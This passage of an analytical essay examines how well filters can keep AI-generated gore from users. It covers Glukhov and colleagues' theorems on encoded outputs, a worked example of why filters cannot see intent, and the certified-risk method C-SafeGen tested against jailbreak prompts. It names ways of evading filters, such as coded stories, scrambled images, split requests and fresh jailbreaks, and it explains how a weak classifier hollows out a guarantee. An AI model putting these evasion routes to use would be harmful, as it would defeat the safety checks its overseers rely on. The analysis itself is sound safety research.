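Text is harder to filter, because a model can write a gory story in code. But a coded story won't shock someone who comes across it by accident, because a reader has to decode it first. Glukhov and colleagues count the coded version as just as forbidden as the original, which makes sense for instructions that could get people killed. For gore, a company could reasonably care much less about a reader who chose to decode the story. The same applies to a picture that a user requests in scrambled form and restores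 later.

Splitting a request into parts also works less well for gore than for ransomware. The parts of a malicious program can each be harmless, but one of the generated pictures has to show the wound unless the user adds it afterwards. If the user adds it with ordinary editing software, the model hasn't produced the gore.

The theorems apply better to violent material that isn't graphic. For example, a calm-looking text that slowly encourages a reader towards violence may do harm that no filter can recognise in time.

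### No exact line to prove anything about

A worst-case guarantee needs an exact definition of what the filter must block. Glukhov and colleagues' set P provides one in theory, but OpenAI's rule doesn't, because its exceptions can depend on facts that aren't in the request or the picture.

Suppose 100 people send exactly the same request for an autopsy picture and receive the same image. Ninety are medical students, and ten want it for a purpose that the rules forbid. A filter that has only the request and the picture must treat all 100 alike. If it blocks them all, it makes 90 mistakes, and if it lets them all through, it makes ten. Blocking at random doesn't help. If it blocks a share q of them, it makes on average

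90q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 80q

mistakes, which is never less than ten. More computing power can't reduce this number, because the missing information isn't in the input. For gore, this is a more serious limit than anything in the cryptographic theorems, and it applies to ordinary models as well as contrived ones.

A company can avoid the problem by writing a rule about the picture alone, similar to Microsoft's rating scale for images. The company then either accepts that the filter will turn away some people with good reasons for their requests, or offers them a separate service that checks who they are.

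A rule against gore has no exact boundary, because people disagree about when an injury becomes graphic and nobody has a mathematical definition of a wound in terms of pixels. Any proof about a gore filter therefore has to rely on a panel of people or another classifier to decide what counts as gore. Testers can only sample the panel's judgments, and the other classifier makes its own mistakes.

### What a certified filter certifies

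*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a guarantee to a language model. While the model writes, a separate classifier checks the text at the end of each "claim", which is roughly a sentence. If the text scores too badly, the software deletes that sentence and has the model write another. If the model gets stuck, the software slightly changes the model's internal numbers to push it towards something different.

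Kang and colleagues define the risk of an answer as

risk = 1 − (the filter's score for "safe")

They run the system on N sample prompts and calculate the average risk, R. They then compute an upper bound, r, on the average risk for all prompts of the same kind. One of their two formulas finds the r above R for which

N × h(R, r) = ln(1/δ)

where δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and

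h(R, r) = R ln(R/r) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − r))

The function h measures how far apart the two rates are and is zero when they are equal. If R is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − r)ᴺ = δ, which gives the rule of three when δ = 5%. If the average risk over 500 prompts is 5%, the tighter of the two formulas gives a bound of about 7.5%.

Kang and colleagues can also start from a target level of risk. They test many settings of the system and keep those whose risk is provably below the target. Testing many settings makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. For example, with 20 settings and an overall 5% chance of error, each test might be allowed a 0.25% chance.

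They tested the system on two Llama models, using two standard sets of harmful requests with jailbreak text added. The measured risk stayed below the 10% target in every setting they tried. The system took about seven seconds per answer, or under five when it reused earlier calculations. Having the model write ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk. These are good results for a method that comes with a guarantee, but a 10% average risk would be far too high for a company that wanted to keep gore away from the public. They also tested only text and reported no separate result for violence.

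The guarantee applies to an average, although the theorem's wording could suggest that it applies to each answer. As with the averages in OpenAI's tests, this average can be low even if one prompt produces a forbidden answer every time.

A more basic weakness is that the filter's own scores define the risk. If it gives a gory answer a perfect safety score, the answer counts as having no risk. A filter that called everything safe would earn a certified risk close to zero. Kang and colleagues used a version of ShieldGemma in some of their tests. A smaller version did badly in Waibl and colleagues' comparison, so many harmful answers could go uncounted even when the certified risk is low. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the filter.

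A statistical guarantee that a filter works may not hold for new kinds of requests or new attacks, because the calculation assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the sample. Adding known jailbreaks to the sample extends the guarantee to similar attacks, but an adaptive attacker will look for different ones.

Kang and colleagues also prove that rewriting sentence by sentence gives the same range of answers as having the model start again from scratch until the filter accepts the whole text. The proof leaves out the step that disturbs the model's internal numbers. It also assumes that if the beginning of an answer is unacceptable, the whole answer is too. That assumption fits gore poorly, because a description of a bloody face may look unacceptable until the next sentence explains that an actor is removing stage make-up.

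A company could adapt the method to gore by having people, rather than a classifier, judge the sample. Suppose it drew 3,000 requests for violent pictures at random from last week's traffic, and a panel found no extreme gore in the pictures users received. By the rule of three, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such requests that week had produced a picture the panel would call extreme. If a new jailbreak began to spread after that week, the company would have to draw a new sample.
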